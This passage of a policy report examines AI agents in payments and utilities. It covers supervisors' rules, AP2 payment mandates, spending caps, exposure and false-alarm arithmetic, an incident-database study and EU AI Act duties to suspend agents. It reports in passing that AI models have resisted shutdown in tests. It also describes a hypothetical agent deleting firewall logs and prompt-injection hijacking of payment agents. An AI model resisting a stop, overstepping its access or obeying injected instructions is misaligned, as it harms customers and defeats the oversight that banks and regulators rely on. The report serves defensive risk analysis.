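The AI Act's high-risk rules leave out most payment agents and do not yet apply to the rest. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers agents directly and in every sector, but it is not legally binding. The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a hypothetical case.

| Risk group | Typical cause | The agencies' example |
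|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | A compromised scheduling component reaches customer accounts, then the agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | The agent takes a harmful shortcut, misreads its task or follows a malicious instruction | An agent that installs software updates deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
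| Structural | Agents and tools depend closely on one another | Agents keep replanning and handing tasks over until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace a result to its cause | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and the scattered logs do not reveal which one erred |

Structural risk most directly affects availability. In the agencies' example, the agents overload the system by passing work among themselves and then accept one another's false outputs as true, though no single component breaks. An operator monitoring each agent separately might miss the cause.

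Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For reversibility, they recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one known to work. They also want operators to rate each kind of action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action. For containment, they recommend isolating high-risk agents from other systems and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also advise operators to widen an agent's powers in phases and withdraw them after failures.

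Some of this advice is difficult to apply to a load-bearing agent. The agencies recommend that agents stop by default and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. The invented bank receives 5,000 fraud alerts a day and has staff for 1,000. If its agent followed this advice and referred more than one alert in five, the queue would grow every day. The agencies also call for failover and for agents that keep working in part when some functions fail, but they do not discuss how much of a service has to keep running.

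The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, which seems to conflict with their remark that agents already support mission-critical work. The agencies may be reporting what organisations do and advising them to do less of it. Both statements could also hold because an agent can perform a low-risk task inside a critical system, such as summarising maintenance records at a power station.

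Neither reading helps much with load-bearing work, because a task that is low-risk each time can be high-risk in total. A mistake on one fraud alert might cost a customer a few hundred pounds. But if the bank cannot process alerts without the agent, losing it disrupts the whole payment service. An operator that rated only individual actions would class the agent as low-risk and might never plan for its absence.

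Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies also assume that agents will do more than low-risk work. For example, they recommend that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and a person's approval. The low-risk limit is probably best read as a starting point, since the agencies also advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. Their advice rests on expert judgement and established security practice. They cite no trials of the controls they recommend, and they acknowledge that existing methods for evaluating agents may only partly capture real conditions.

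### How financial supervisors treat agents

Financial supervisors in Britain, the United States, the euro area and Singapore have binding rules on continuity, but on AI they have mostly issued guidance, proposals or questions to banks.

| Jurisdiction | Binding rules that reach an agent's service | Guidance | Proposals and scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Operational resilience rules, including impact tolerances | Model-risk principles for larger banks | Pressure on banks to improve recovery plans |
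| United States | Continuity rules for systemically important payment systems | Model-risk guidance on the pattern set in 2011 | Questions to banks about controlling autonomous systems |
| Euro area | DORA; AI Act requirements for credit scoring from December 2027 | Commission guidelines on high-risk systems, in draft | Pressure on recovery plans; a deadline for closing cyber-security gaps |
| Singapore | Four-hour yearly limit on unscheduled downtime | Existing principles on the responsible use of AI | Proposed AI risk guidelines that cover agents; proposed changes to how banks count downtime |

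Model-risk guidance is the closest that most banking supervisors come to rules about AI. Supervisors developed it out of concern that banks were relying on faulty calculations. They ask banks to list their models, have independent staff check them and limit the use of those that perform badly. Whether the guidance covers an agent depends on how it defines a model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued influential guidance, known as SR 11-7, that defined a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A fraud score fits that definition, but an agent's decision to open a customer's records and put a payment on hold does not fit easily.

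Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority uses a broader definition of a model, which includes qualitative outputs as well as numbers, in the principles it has applied since May 2024. These are formal expectations, not rules, and apply to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. An agent could count as a model at such a bank, but checking it would be difficult. A validator can run last year's payments through a fraud-scoring model and compare the scores with the frauds that came to light. An agent's result also depends on which tools it chooses and what they return at the time, so replaying old cases covers only some of what it might do.

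In Singapore, MAS went furthest in addressing agents when it consulted on guidelines for AI risk in November 2025. The proposal covered all financial institutions and expressly included AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. The reliance assessment is closer to the load-bearing test than anything in the AI Act. Unlike MAS's four-hour downtime limit, which is law, its guidelines carry no penalties of their own, though MAS considers compliance when it assesses a firm's risk.

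Bank supervisors increased their scrutiny of AI in autumn 2026. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. It also said the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report relies on six unnamed sources, so the exact questions are uncertain.

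中财网's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), a brief Chinese account of the same scrutiny, says American regulators were asking whether banks set clear limits on their AI systems, how they monitor and approve what the systems do, whether they can audit decisions, and how quickly they can shut an autonomous system down. The regulators were mainly gathering information and had issued no binding new rules, but they wanted banks to have backups fully independent of their main systems. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' policies on liability for AI agents were unfair.

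Much of the other supervisory activity on AI concerns attackers or customers rather than the agents banks deploy in their own services. In May, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) described the ECB as acting on AI's effect on cyber risk while American regulators had set no formal expectations. By July the ECB had given banks until 31 October to close AI-related gaps in their cyber defences (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The demand also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. A bank could meet it in full and still have no fallback if its own fraud agent failed.

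EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a November warning by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr that automated agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank could respond. The bank cannot switch those agents off, because they belong to its depositors.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

In 2025 Britain's FCA announced that it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would apply its existing ones, including those on consumer protection and senior managers' responsibility. Customers who cannot pay their rent suffer the same harm whether an agent or a database failed, and a rule about the service covers both. Such a rule also avoids disputes over definitions, which can greatly affect how an agent is regulated, as the AI Act's treatment of the pump agent shows.

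The Five Eyes agencies similarly advise organisations to manage AI within their existing cyber-security frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. In the omnibus, EU legislators also tried to avoid duplicating product-specific rules, but kept the AI Act itself.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee takes the other side. In January 2026 it criticised the British authorities' "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing rules apply. It did not call for a new law for agents, but it complained partly that firms cannot tell what general rules require of them. Perez's view of agents as a class of their own also points towards more specific rules.

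The Five Eyes agencies also supply evidence for this side, warning that governance designed for people does not always work for agents and calling for evaluations made specifically for agents. A bank can give a junior employee a payment limit and expect the employee to ask before splitting a large transfer into smaller ones, but an agent may split the transfer because nothing in its instructions forbids it. If a rule requires only "appropriate controls", each bank has to discover this problem for itself.

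Rules that apply to one firm at a time may also miss risks that firms share. Most uses of AI in European finance still involve limited autonomy, according to ECB president Christine Lagarde's remarks in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), but agents are beginning to gain discretion in areas such as trading strategies. Many firms that rely on similar models could react the same way at once. Even if each bank stays within its impact tolerance in its own tests, all of them could lose or suspend their agents on the same day.

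The two sides disagree more about agents that keep running and do the wrong thing than about outages. Existing continuity rules cover the loss of an agent, at least where the service has a limit on interruption, and a separate rule would add little. They are much vaguer about how much authority an agent may hold, which of its actions must be reversible and what record it must leave. These gaps are a reason for specific guidance, though not necessarily a new statute. No supervisor has published results that compare the two approaches. If the reports from October are accurate, American regulators are already asking banks about limits, audit and shutdown, and banks have to answer without a published standard for what is enough.

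## Limiting what a payment agent can do before it acts

Continuity rules largely leave banks to decide how much authority an agent may hold. This decision matters in payments because a completed transfer is hard to reverse. A bank can set limits in advance that block an agent's mistaken payments or keep them small. But most limits also stop some payments that customers want, so a tight limit on a load-bearing agent can itself interrupt the service.

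### One payment through three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe propose dividing payments into three layers. In the intent layer, an agent turns a person's goal into a structured instruction. The control layer authorises or refuses the instruction using fixed rules that people choose, and the settlement layer moves the money. The language model works only in the intent layer, so an auditor can reproduce the decision to authorise or refuse a payment. This design is a recommendation, and not all existing payment systems follow it.

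The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an example of how the control layer could work. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, further work on the standard will take place in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login standards.

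AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example of a mandate that has a $200 limit, permits one merchant and expires after one hour. Suppose the customer asks the intent layer for a pair of shoes in ordinary language. The agent drafts an open mandate and repeats its understanding to the customer, who approves the mandate on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. The mandate names the agent's digital key, so no other agent can use the mandate. When the agent finds the shoes for $199, the merchant signs the contents of the basket and the agent signs a closed mandate for that basket. The agent then passes on both mandates.

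In the control layer, the company that holds the customer's card details checks the signatures, merchant, expiry time and amount. A code computed from the signed basket ties the payment to those shoes, so changing the basket would invalidate the mandate. The merchant separately checks that the agent may buy these goods. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to perform these checks, even if the company uses language models elsewhere. A price of $199 passes, and the company releases a payment credential. At $202, the company would return an error, and the agent would have to find a cheaper pair or ask for a new mandate. The card network and the customer's bank also apply their usual fraud and sanctions checks.

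The settlement layer executes an authorised card payment unchanged, without reassessing whether the purchase was a good one. The agent and the companies involved receive signed receipts, which they can use with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

These checks confirm that the payment matches the mandate, but the mandate itself may not be what the customer wanted. If the agent misunderstood the request and the customer approved the draft without reading it closely, every check would still pass.

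AP2 is for agents that shop for customers. Its initial version supports card payments, and bank transfers are planned. A bank's own payment-routing agent would need a different mandate. The customer's order already fixes the payee and the amount, so the control layer could reject any instruction that changed either and let the agent choose only among approved routes. A faulty agent might then pick a slow or expensive route, but it could not send the money to anyone other than the payee in the order.

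Because every payment has to pass through the control layer, its downtime counts in the availability calculation along with the agent's.

### Controls at the boundary

A bank needs to know which agent is making a request and on whose authority. British and EU rules generally require two independent proofs of a customer's identity for an electronic payment, such as a PIN and a fingerprint, and an agent cannot supply these in the usual way. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, once the customer has provided the proofs, though current rules do not expressly provide for this. Two industry leaders warned at a banking conference in June that banks had not built their identity and fraud controls for software that acts as the customer (Pape, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, 2026).

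Identity checks cannot show that an agent is behaving properly. In a prompt injection attack, someone hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads, and the agent keeps its valid credentials. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a summary of a meeting held in June, notes that one such attack could exploit a weakness shared by thousands of agents at once. A list of permitted payees would still block transfers to the attacker's account, provided the agent could not add names to it.

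Value caps can apply to each payment or to a running total. AP2 supports both, but its running total covers only one mandate, and someone has to keep track of it. If a bank ran ten copies of an agent, each with its own £100,000 limit, together they could send £1 million.

Caps also depend on getting the units right. Griffin's *Why agentic payments need guard rails* describes tests at the payments company Ralio in which agents converting between pounds and pence accidentally multiplied amounts by 100. AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the limit in whole cents, and the $200 example correctly uses 20000, but a shorter example uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would allow a hundred times the intended amount.

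Rate caps limit how often an agent can pay. AP2's frequency settings range from daily to annual, with an "on demand" option and an optional maximum number of payments, but none of them limits payments per second. A bank would have to enforce that limit in its own systems. Davidovic and Tourpe also describe programmable digital wallets that can limit the amount and speed of spending.

Another way to cap an agent's spending is to give it a wallet that holds only the money it may spend, but that money sits idle until the agent needs it. *AgentBank* (2026) proposes a shared pool instead, with code on a blockchain enforcing each agent's spending limit. In simulations, this design needed 52–77% less idle money than separate wallets did. However, a shared pool can run short if many agents withdraw at once.

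Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-value or high-risk payments. The threshold for approval determines how many reviewers the bank needs. If an agent makes five payments a second and 1% need approval, reviewers receive 180 requests an hour. At three minutes each, those requests would occupy nine people full-time. Davidovic and Tourpe also warn that waiting for approval can leave a bank short of money for other payments.

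A mandate also has to be revocable. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival design from a banking standards body, criticises AP2 for lacking a way to withdraw a running agent's authority and for not recording which policy permitted a payment. Its criticism uses terms from an earlier version of AP2. Version 0.2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which reduces the need for revocation, but a compromised agent with an hour left on its mandate could keep spending for that hour.

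### An agent that decides which payments to send first

An agent can also do harm by holding valid payments back, which payee lists and value caps do not prevent. The best evidence on this comes from the systems large banks use to pay one another. These systems settle each payment individually with money held at the central bank. A bank must decide how much money to set aside each morning and which payments to send first. If it sets aside too little, payments wait, but setting aside more than it needs is costly.

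In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model could make these decisions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model, with no special training, three short written scenarios and ran each one ten times in separate sessions.

In the simplest scenario, the bank had $10, two $1 payments waiting and a possible urgent $10 payment to come. The model delayed both small payments in all ten runs. When Aldasoro and Desai lowered the probability of the urgent payment, the model still delayed both payments in every run at 0.5% and in seven runs out of ten at 0.1%. These results measure only the model's consistency. Delaying two customers' payments because of a 0.5% risk may be a mistake, but the scenario didn't specify the cost of delay, which would be needed to judge that.

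In another scenario, the bank had $10 and two payments waiting, of $1 and $2. It had a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of needing $10 for an urgent payment. In nine runs the model sent only the $1 payment. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that this was not fully optimal. Sending the $2 payment would have settled more at the same risk, because after either payment the bank would need the incoming $2 to cover the urgent one, and that $2 would be enough.

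The remaining scenario covered several periods and included costs for setting money aside, delaying payments and borrowing. In eight runs the model set aside $5, a reasonable amount that would be enough if two expected receipts of $5 both arrived. But it greatly understated the risk of a shortfall. It put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045%, reasoning that this would happen only if both receipts failed, when the bank would fall short if either one failed. Each had a 1% chance of failing and the urgent payment was 90% likely, so the true chance of a shortfall was about 1.8%.

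Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT complete an online multiple-choice form. Some questions described suspicious orders, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help in these cases, but the paper gives no score.

Aldasoro and Desai concluded in their working paper that the model "closely replicates" prudent practice, but in the later journal version they describe its recommendations as "broadly consistent" with that practice. The study did not connect the model to a payment system or compare it with human cash managers. It also used one agent at a time, so it could not show what happens when many banks' agents wait for incoming money before they pay. Each bank's waiting would delay payments to the others, possibly until all payments stopped. A bank that used such an agent could add a fixed rule to the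 control layer, such as a maximum delay for each payment.

### How much money is exposed

A bank can estimate how much money a faulty agent would send wrongly before anyone contained it:

exposure = payments per second × average value × share wrong × seconds until contained

Suppose an agent makes five payments a second, averaging £200, and the bank takes 12 minutes (720 seconds) to contain it. If every payment is wrong, the exposure is 5 × £200 × 720 = £720,000. If 2% are wrong, it is £14,400. The final loss may be smaller if the bank recovers some of the money, or larger if an attacker targets high-value payments, which would raise the average wrong payment above £200.

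A £100,000 cap on each payment would make no difference here, because even a £200 payment accidentally multiplied by 100 would be only £20,000. A £100,000 cap on the running total would stop payments after 100 seconds, because the agent sends £1,000 a second.

| Share of payments wrong | Exposure without a cap | Exposure with a £100,000 total cap | Valid payments blocked in the 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
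| All | £720,000 | £100,000 | None |
| 2% | £14,400 | £2,000 | £607,600 |
| None | None | None | £620,000 |

If every payment is wrong, the cap prevents £620,000 of wrong payments and blocks no valid ones. If 2% are wrong, it prevents £12,400 of wrong payments but blocks 3,038 valid ones, worth £607,600. The bank would be turning away £49 of valid payments for every £1 of wrong ones. The bank would also reach the cap on an ordinary day with no fault.

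To avoid interrupting normal business, the bank would have to set any cap above £720,000 every 12 minutes. That would still catch a surge such as the hundredfold error, which would raise the flow to £100,000 a second, but it would miss an agent that sent the usual amounts to the wrong people.

A narrower cap may work better. Suppose 5% of the agent's valid payments go to new payees, and the bank limits payments to new payees to £100,000 in any 12 minutes. Valid payments would use £36,000 of that limit. If the agent began sending everything to unfamiliar accounts, it would reach the limit in 100 seconds, and the bank could still pay established payees. If only 2% of payments were wrongly sent to new payees, new payees would receive about £50,000 in 12 minutes, and the cap would not take effect. The bank would have to find those errors by monitoring.

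### Delaying finality for risky transfers

Another proposal is to delay finality, the point after which a payment cannot be revoked, for transfers that look risky. Davidovic and Tourpe keep settlement irrevocable in their model but recognise that errors may be impossible to reverse after finality, which is the problem a delay would address.

In the example where every payment is wrong, a 15-minute delay on all payments would let the bank cancel the full £720,000, because it contains the agent after 12 minutes. With a 10-minute delay, £120,000 of payments from the first two minutes would already be final. The longer delay would also keep about £900,000 of customers' money waiting at any time. Delaying only the transfers that the bank flags as risky would hold up less money, but it would not help with wrong payments that the bank failed to flag.

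A bank that held an instant payment for 15 minutes would miss the EU's ten-second deadline. It could instead credit the payee on time and keep the payment reversible for 15 minutes, but this probably would not satisfy the EU rule, and a shop could not safely hand over goods until the 15 minutes had passed.

A payment is easier to delay before the payer's bank receives the order, because the ten-second limit starts then. A customer's shopping agent could hold a risky order for an hour before submitting it, but a bank's own agent doesn't have that time because it starts work after the order arrives. The bank could refuse the instant payment and offer a slower transfer instead, which might suit a large payment to a new supplier but not a purchase at a till. Powers to hold payments suspected of fraud may not help, because an agent's mistake may involve no fraud.

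### Who bears the loss

Participants in the June roundtable discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202. If the limit is part of a signed mandate, the control layer should refuse the payment, and a company that let the payment through would be an obvious candidate to bear the loss. AP2 supplies evidence but leaves liability to the payment networks.

According to Clifford Chance, participants thought that existing British rules could cover consumer purchases with clear mandates. Starting a payment on someone's behalf is already a regulated activity, so the agent's operator would need to be authorised or work through an authorised company. Businesses could mostly allocate losses by contract. Open-ended instructions are harder, because an agent told to achieve a goal can spend a great deal without exceeding any stated limit. Participants expected lawsuits over this.

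In the United States, customers carry more of the risk in disputes with their banks. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for what that party does with them. The exceptions are when the bank has been told that the user withdrew the authority or the bank breached its own security procedures. Goodwin considers disputes between users and the platforms that run the agents much less settled.

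British banks must generally refund payments that a customer did not authorise. A customer who uses an AI agent may have authorised the agent but not the particular payment. The government has asked whether its rules on consent, authentication and unauthorised payments still suit AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom consultation on modernisation of payments regulation* (2026). The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). In 2025 the FCA planned no extra rules for AI, but in March 2026 it said it would consider whether agent payments need them, according to Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026).

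Freshfields suggests that, until then, Britain's scheme for authorised payment fraud may indicate what regulators would do. Under that scheme, when criminals trick a customer into sending money, the sending bank in most cases reimburses the customer up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half the cost. The 3,600 wrong payments in the exposure example are each well below that limit, so if the same rule applied, the sending and receiving banks would share the whole £720,000, before any exceptions or deductions.

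The comparison is weaker when no criminal is involved. A receiving bank that let a fraudster open an account arguably shares the blame. But if an agent buys the wrong flight from an honest airline, the airline's bank has done nothing wrong, and the airline can refund the money itself. Full reimbursement might also make customers less careful about the mandates they approve, although many may not understand those mandates anyway.

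A load-bearing agent usually works for the bank, which makes the customer's position simpler. If the agent changes the payee on a customer's order, the customer has not authorised the payment, and the bank would ordinarily have to refund it. The bank could then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Freshfields advises banks to consider sharing this risk by contract, and banks can use the figure from the exposure formula in that negotiation. A developer that limited its liability to £50,000 would cover about 7% of a £720,000 loss.

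## Deciding when to intervene, and who may order it

The longer a bank takes to contain a faulty payment agent, the more money it can lose. The bank has to notice the fault, decide what to do and reach someone with the authority to act. In the earlier example of a two-hour limit on downtime, it had 30 minutes for all of this. If noticing the fault took 20 minutes, a committee that needed 15 minutes to convene would decide too late. An operator therefore has to settle in advance which signals justify a stop and who on duty may order it. Suppliers and public authorities can also stop an agent, sometimes without the operator's agreement.

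### Signals that something is wrong

A breached limit is the easiest signal to act on, because ordinary program code can detect it with certainty. One refused payment may be a harmless mistake, but fifty refusals in a minute suggest a fault or a hijacked agent.

A monitoring program can catch some harmful actions that stay within the limits by comparing an agent's current actions with its past ones and flagging large differences. Suppose the pump-scheduling agent suddenly plans all its pumping for the early evening, when electricity is usually expensive. The agent may have misread the tariff, or the electricity company may have changed its prices. The program can flag the new schedule, but someone has to find out why it changed.

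Customers and payees also report harm, such as missing wages. Their reports are often more specific than a statistical alarm, but they come after the damage. In the exposure example, the bank contained the agent in 12 minutes, and few customers would have noticed a wrong payment by then.

Warnings can also come from outside the operator. A supplier may find a fault in a model that many operators use, or a public authority may learn of an attack on other firms. But Perez points out that banks, hospitals and airlines often encounter incidents before the model's provider does, yet cannot inspect the model and have to rely on the provider's account of it.

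### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful actions may be so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank's agents take 10 million actions a day, including 10 harmful ones, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would raise, on average, 9.5 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

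If every alarm shut the agents down, the bank would have no service. Ten thousand alarms a day is one every 8.6 seconds, so the next shutdown would usually come within seconds of a restart. Having staff check each alarm first, at three minutes an alarm, would take 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the cost of acting as well as on the chance that the alarm is real. If *p* is that chance, intervening is worthwhile on average when

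*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless intervention

With *p* at about one in a thousand, the harm prevented has to be about a thousand times the cost of a needless intervention. Shutting down a load-bearing agent over a single suspicious payment would rarely pass this test, but holding the payment might. If a needless hold costs the bank and its customer £0.50, holds are worthwhile once the average harmful payment exceeds about £500. The bank would have to reject an instant payment rather than hold it, which costs the customer more.

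The same detector becomes much more reliable when an agent breaks down and makes many mistakes.

| Harmful actions among 10 million | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 950 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 200,000 (2% of all actions) | 190,000 | 9,800 | 95% |

The bank can therefore stop the agents automatically when there is a burst of alarms. At 10 million actions a day, the agents take about 6,900 a minute and normally cause about seven false alarms. If 2% of their actions became harmful, the detector would raise about 139 alarms a minute. A rule that stopped the agents after 30 alarms within a minute would then take effect in about 13 seconds. If false alarms occurred independently, there would almost never be 30 in a minute by chance.

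In practice, though, false alarms may not be independent. On payday, or after a large employer changes its bank, thousands of legitimate payments may look unusual at once. The bank would have to test the threshold against such days. An automatic stop would still interrupt the service unless a fallback was ready. The burst rule also doesn't catch the 10 harmful actions on an ordinary day, which the bank has to catch one at a time.

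A stricter detector would help, but for half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in a million, a thousandth of the previous rate. It would probably also miss more of the harmful ones. Rechecking each alarm with a second, equally accurate detector would leave about nine real alarms and ten false ones, but only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Two detectors built on the same model, or trained on the same past payments, may be wrong about the same customers.

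### Perez's study of AI incidents

The incident record mentioned earlier suggests that operators will stop their systems too rarely, although false alarms might suggest the opposite. Perez began with 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database and used 80 of them to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each coded the other 1,400 without access to the other's answers. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

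In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. An intervention counts as a stop only if someone interrupts the system while the harm is under way. For example, when a security robot collided with a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but this doesn't count as a stop because the harm was already complete.

Of the 241 stops recorded in the database, 76 were companies' own decisions, such as withdrawing a product. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off 34 systems. Only 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, so people and institutions did most of the stopping.

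Perez also asked why the other 972 systems kept running. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was conceivable, but Perez found that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technical capacity in 126. For agentic systems, technical capacity was the more common gap, missing in 30 of 35 cases. Fifteen of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

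The figures for missing authority are less certain than the overall figure of 80%. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Agreement on feasibility scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled disagreements using rules registered before the results were final, and used personal judgement in the hardest cases. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. Another rule automatically classed deepfakes and similar content as a problem of missing authority. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases, so the total depends heavily on it.

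The study probably represents banks and utilities poorly. The database relies on public reports, which cover visible harms such as deepfakes more often than failures inside a bank that customers never hear about. A stop that prevented harm is also less likely to make the news. Only about 10% of the incidents involved agentic systems, mostly ones that caused physical harm. The incident reports that banks and utilities send to their supervisors would be better evidence, but supervisors usually keep them confidential.

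Missing legal authority is also unlikely to be a problem for a bank that runs its own agent, because the bank can switch off its own software. Such cases are hard to classify in the study. If an operator could stop its system but had no legal duty to, a coder might reasonably record the stop as either available or absent, and the two models disagreed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents. The 340 cases in which somebody could have acted but did not may be more useful to banks and utilities.

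### Who controls each part of an agent

An operator may have full legal authority over an agent but control only part of it. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the underlying processors and the power supply. A bank usually controls the connections to its own payment system, while the supplier controls the model. If the bank cuts off one tool, the agent's program may retry it or use another tool.

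AI models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so a stop must work even if the agent does not cooperate. A bank can place the stop in the control layer, which the agent cannot access. The bank should also check that a stop command comes from someone entitled to give it, since an attacker who could forge a command could interrupt the payment service.

### Suspension under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the power to stop a high-risk system among four actors. In this setting, the operator is the "deployer", the Act's term for the organisation that uses a system.

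| Actor | What it may or must do | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Human overseer (Article 14) | May interrupt the system | No outside body |
| Operator, as deployer (Article 26) | Must suspend its use of a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority |
| Provider (Article 20) | Must correct a system that breaks the Act's requirements, or disable, withdraw or recall it | Distributors, deployers, importers and its own EU representative |
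| Market surveillance authority (Article 79) | May require correction, withdrawal or recall, and may restrict or ban the system if the company does not act | The European Commission and other EU countries, if the problem crosses borders or the authority imposes its own measures |

Article 14 requires the provider to build in a way to halt the system in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the operator to appoint overseers with the competence, training and authority to use it. Appointing them comes closest to the decision that operators have to make in advance about who may order a stop. Perez notes that no public authority can press the button itself.

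The operator must suspend the system when it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. The operator makes that judgement itself, using the provider's instructions. The article makes no exception for a system that a service cannot do without. If the pump-scheduling agent counted as high-risk and began to endanger the water supply, the utility would have to suspend it, even if the pumps would then stop. The utility would need a fallback to meet both this duty and its duty to supply water.

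After a serious incident, the operator must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Perez would have the operator tell the provider and the authority at the same time. Financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the governance rules in financial law. That exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend still appears to apply to them.

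A market surveillance authority acts much more slowly. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, it first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority may restrict or ban the system only after the company fails to act. Fifteen working days is three weeks, far longer than the *T* of any agent in the earlier examples, so the operator or the provider would have to handle an emergency.

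Each actor learns from the notifications what another has found or done, but none has to confirm that the system has stopped running. Perez criticises the Act for this gap. If the bank has told its cloud company to stop a program, the bank should check for itself that the program has stopped.

These provisions also take effect at different times. The authority's powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The operator's duties take effect on 2 December 2027, along with the other requirements for Annex III systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Until then, an authority can evaluate a utility's agent but presumably cannot fault it for breaking high-risk requirements that do not yet apply. Most payment agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the duty to suspend would not cover them even after that date.

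### Reporting deadlines

An operator that stops an agent may also have to report the incident to its supervisor. In the EU, banks and most other financial firms report under DORA, with deadlines set by a 2025 delegated regulation, and utilities report under NIS2.

| | First notice | Fuller report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Four hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it learns of the incident | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the fuller report |
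| NIS2 | 24 hours after the operator learns of the incident | 72 hours after it learns of the incident | One month after the fuller report |

Suppose a bank notices at 9 a.m. that its payment agent has failed, and classifies the incident as major at 11 a.m. Under DORA, it must send the first notice by 3 p.m. If it took until 8 a.m. the next day to classify the incident, it would have only an hour to send the notice, which is also due within 24 hours of noticing the failure. Under NIS2, a water company that noticed a fault at 9 a.m. would have until 9 a.m. the next day, however quickly it judged the fault to be significant.

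Neither law requires the operator to get its supervisor's permission before stopping an agent. For a utility whose *T* is six hours, the first notice may come long after the decision. A planned stop that causes no significant disruption may not be reportable, but a stop that interrupts the service could itself create a reportable incident.

The AI Act sets its own, slower deadlines. Article 73 gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone may have died, and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Under the draft guidance, companies in sectors with their own reporting rules, including critical infrastructure under NIS2, would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights and would report everything else under their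 sector's rules.

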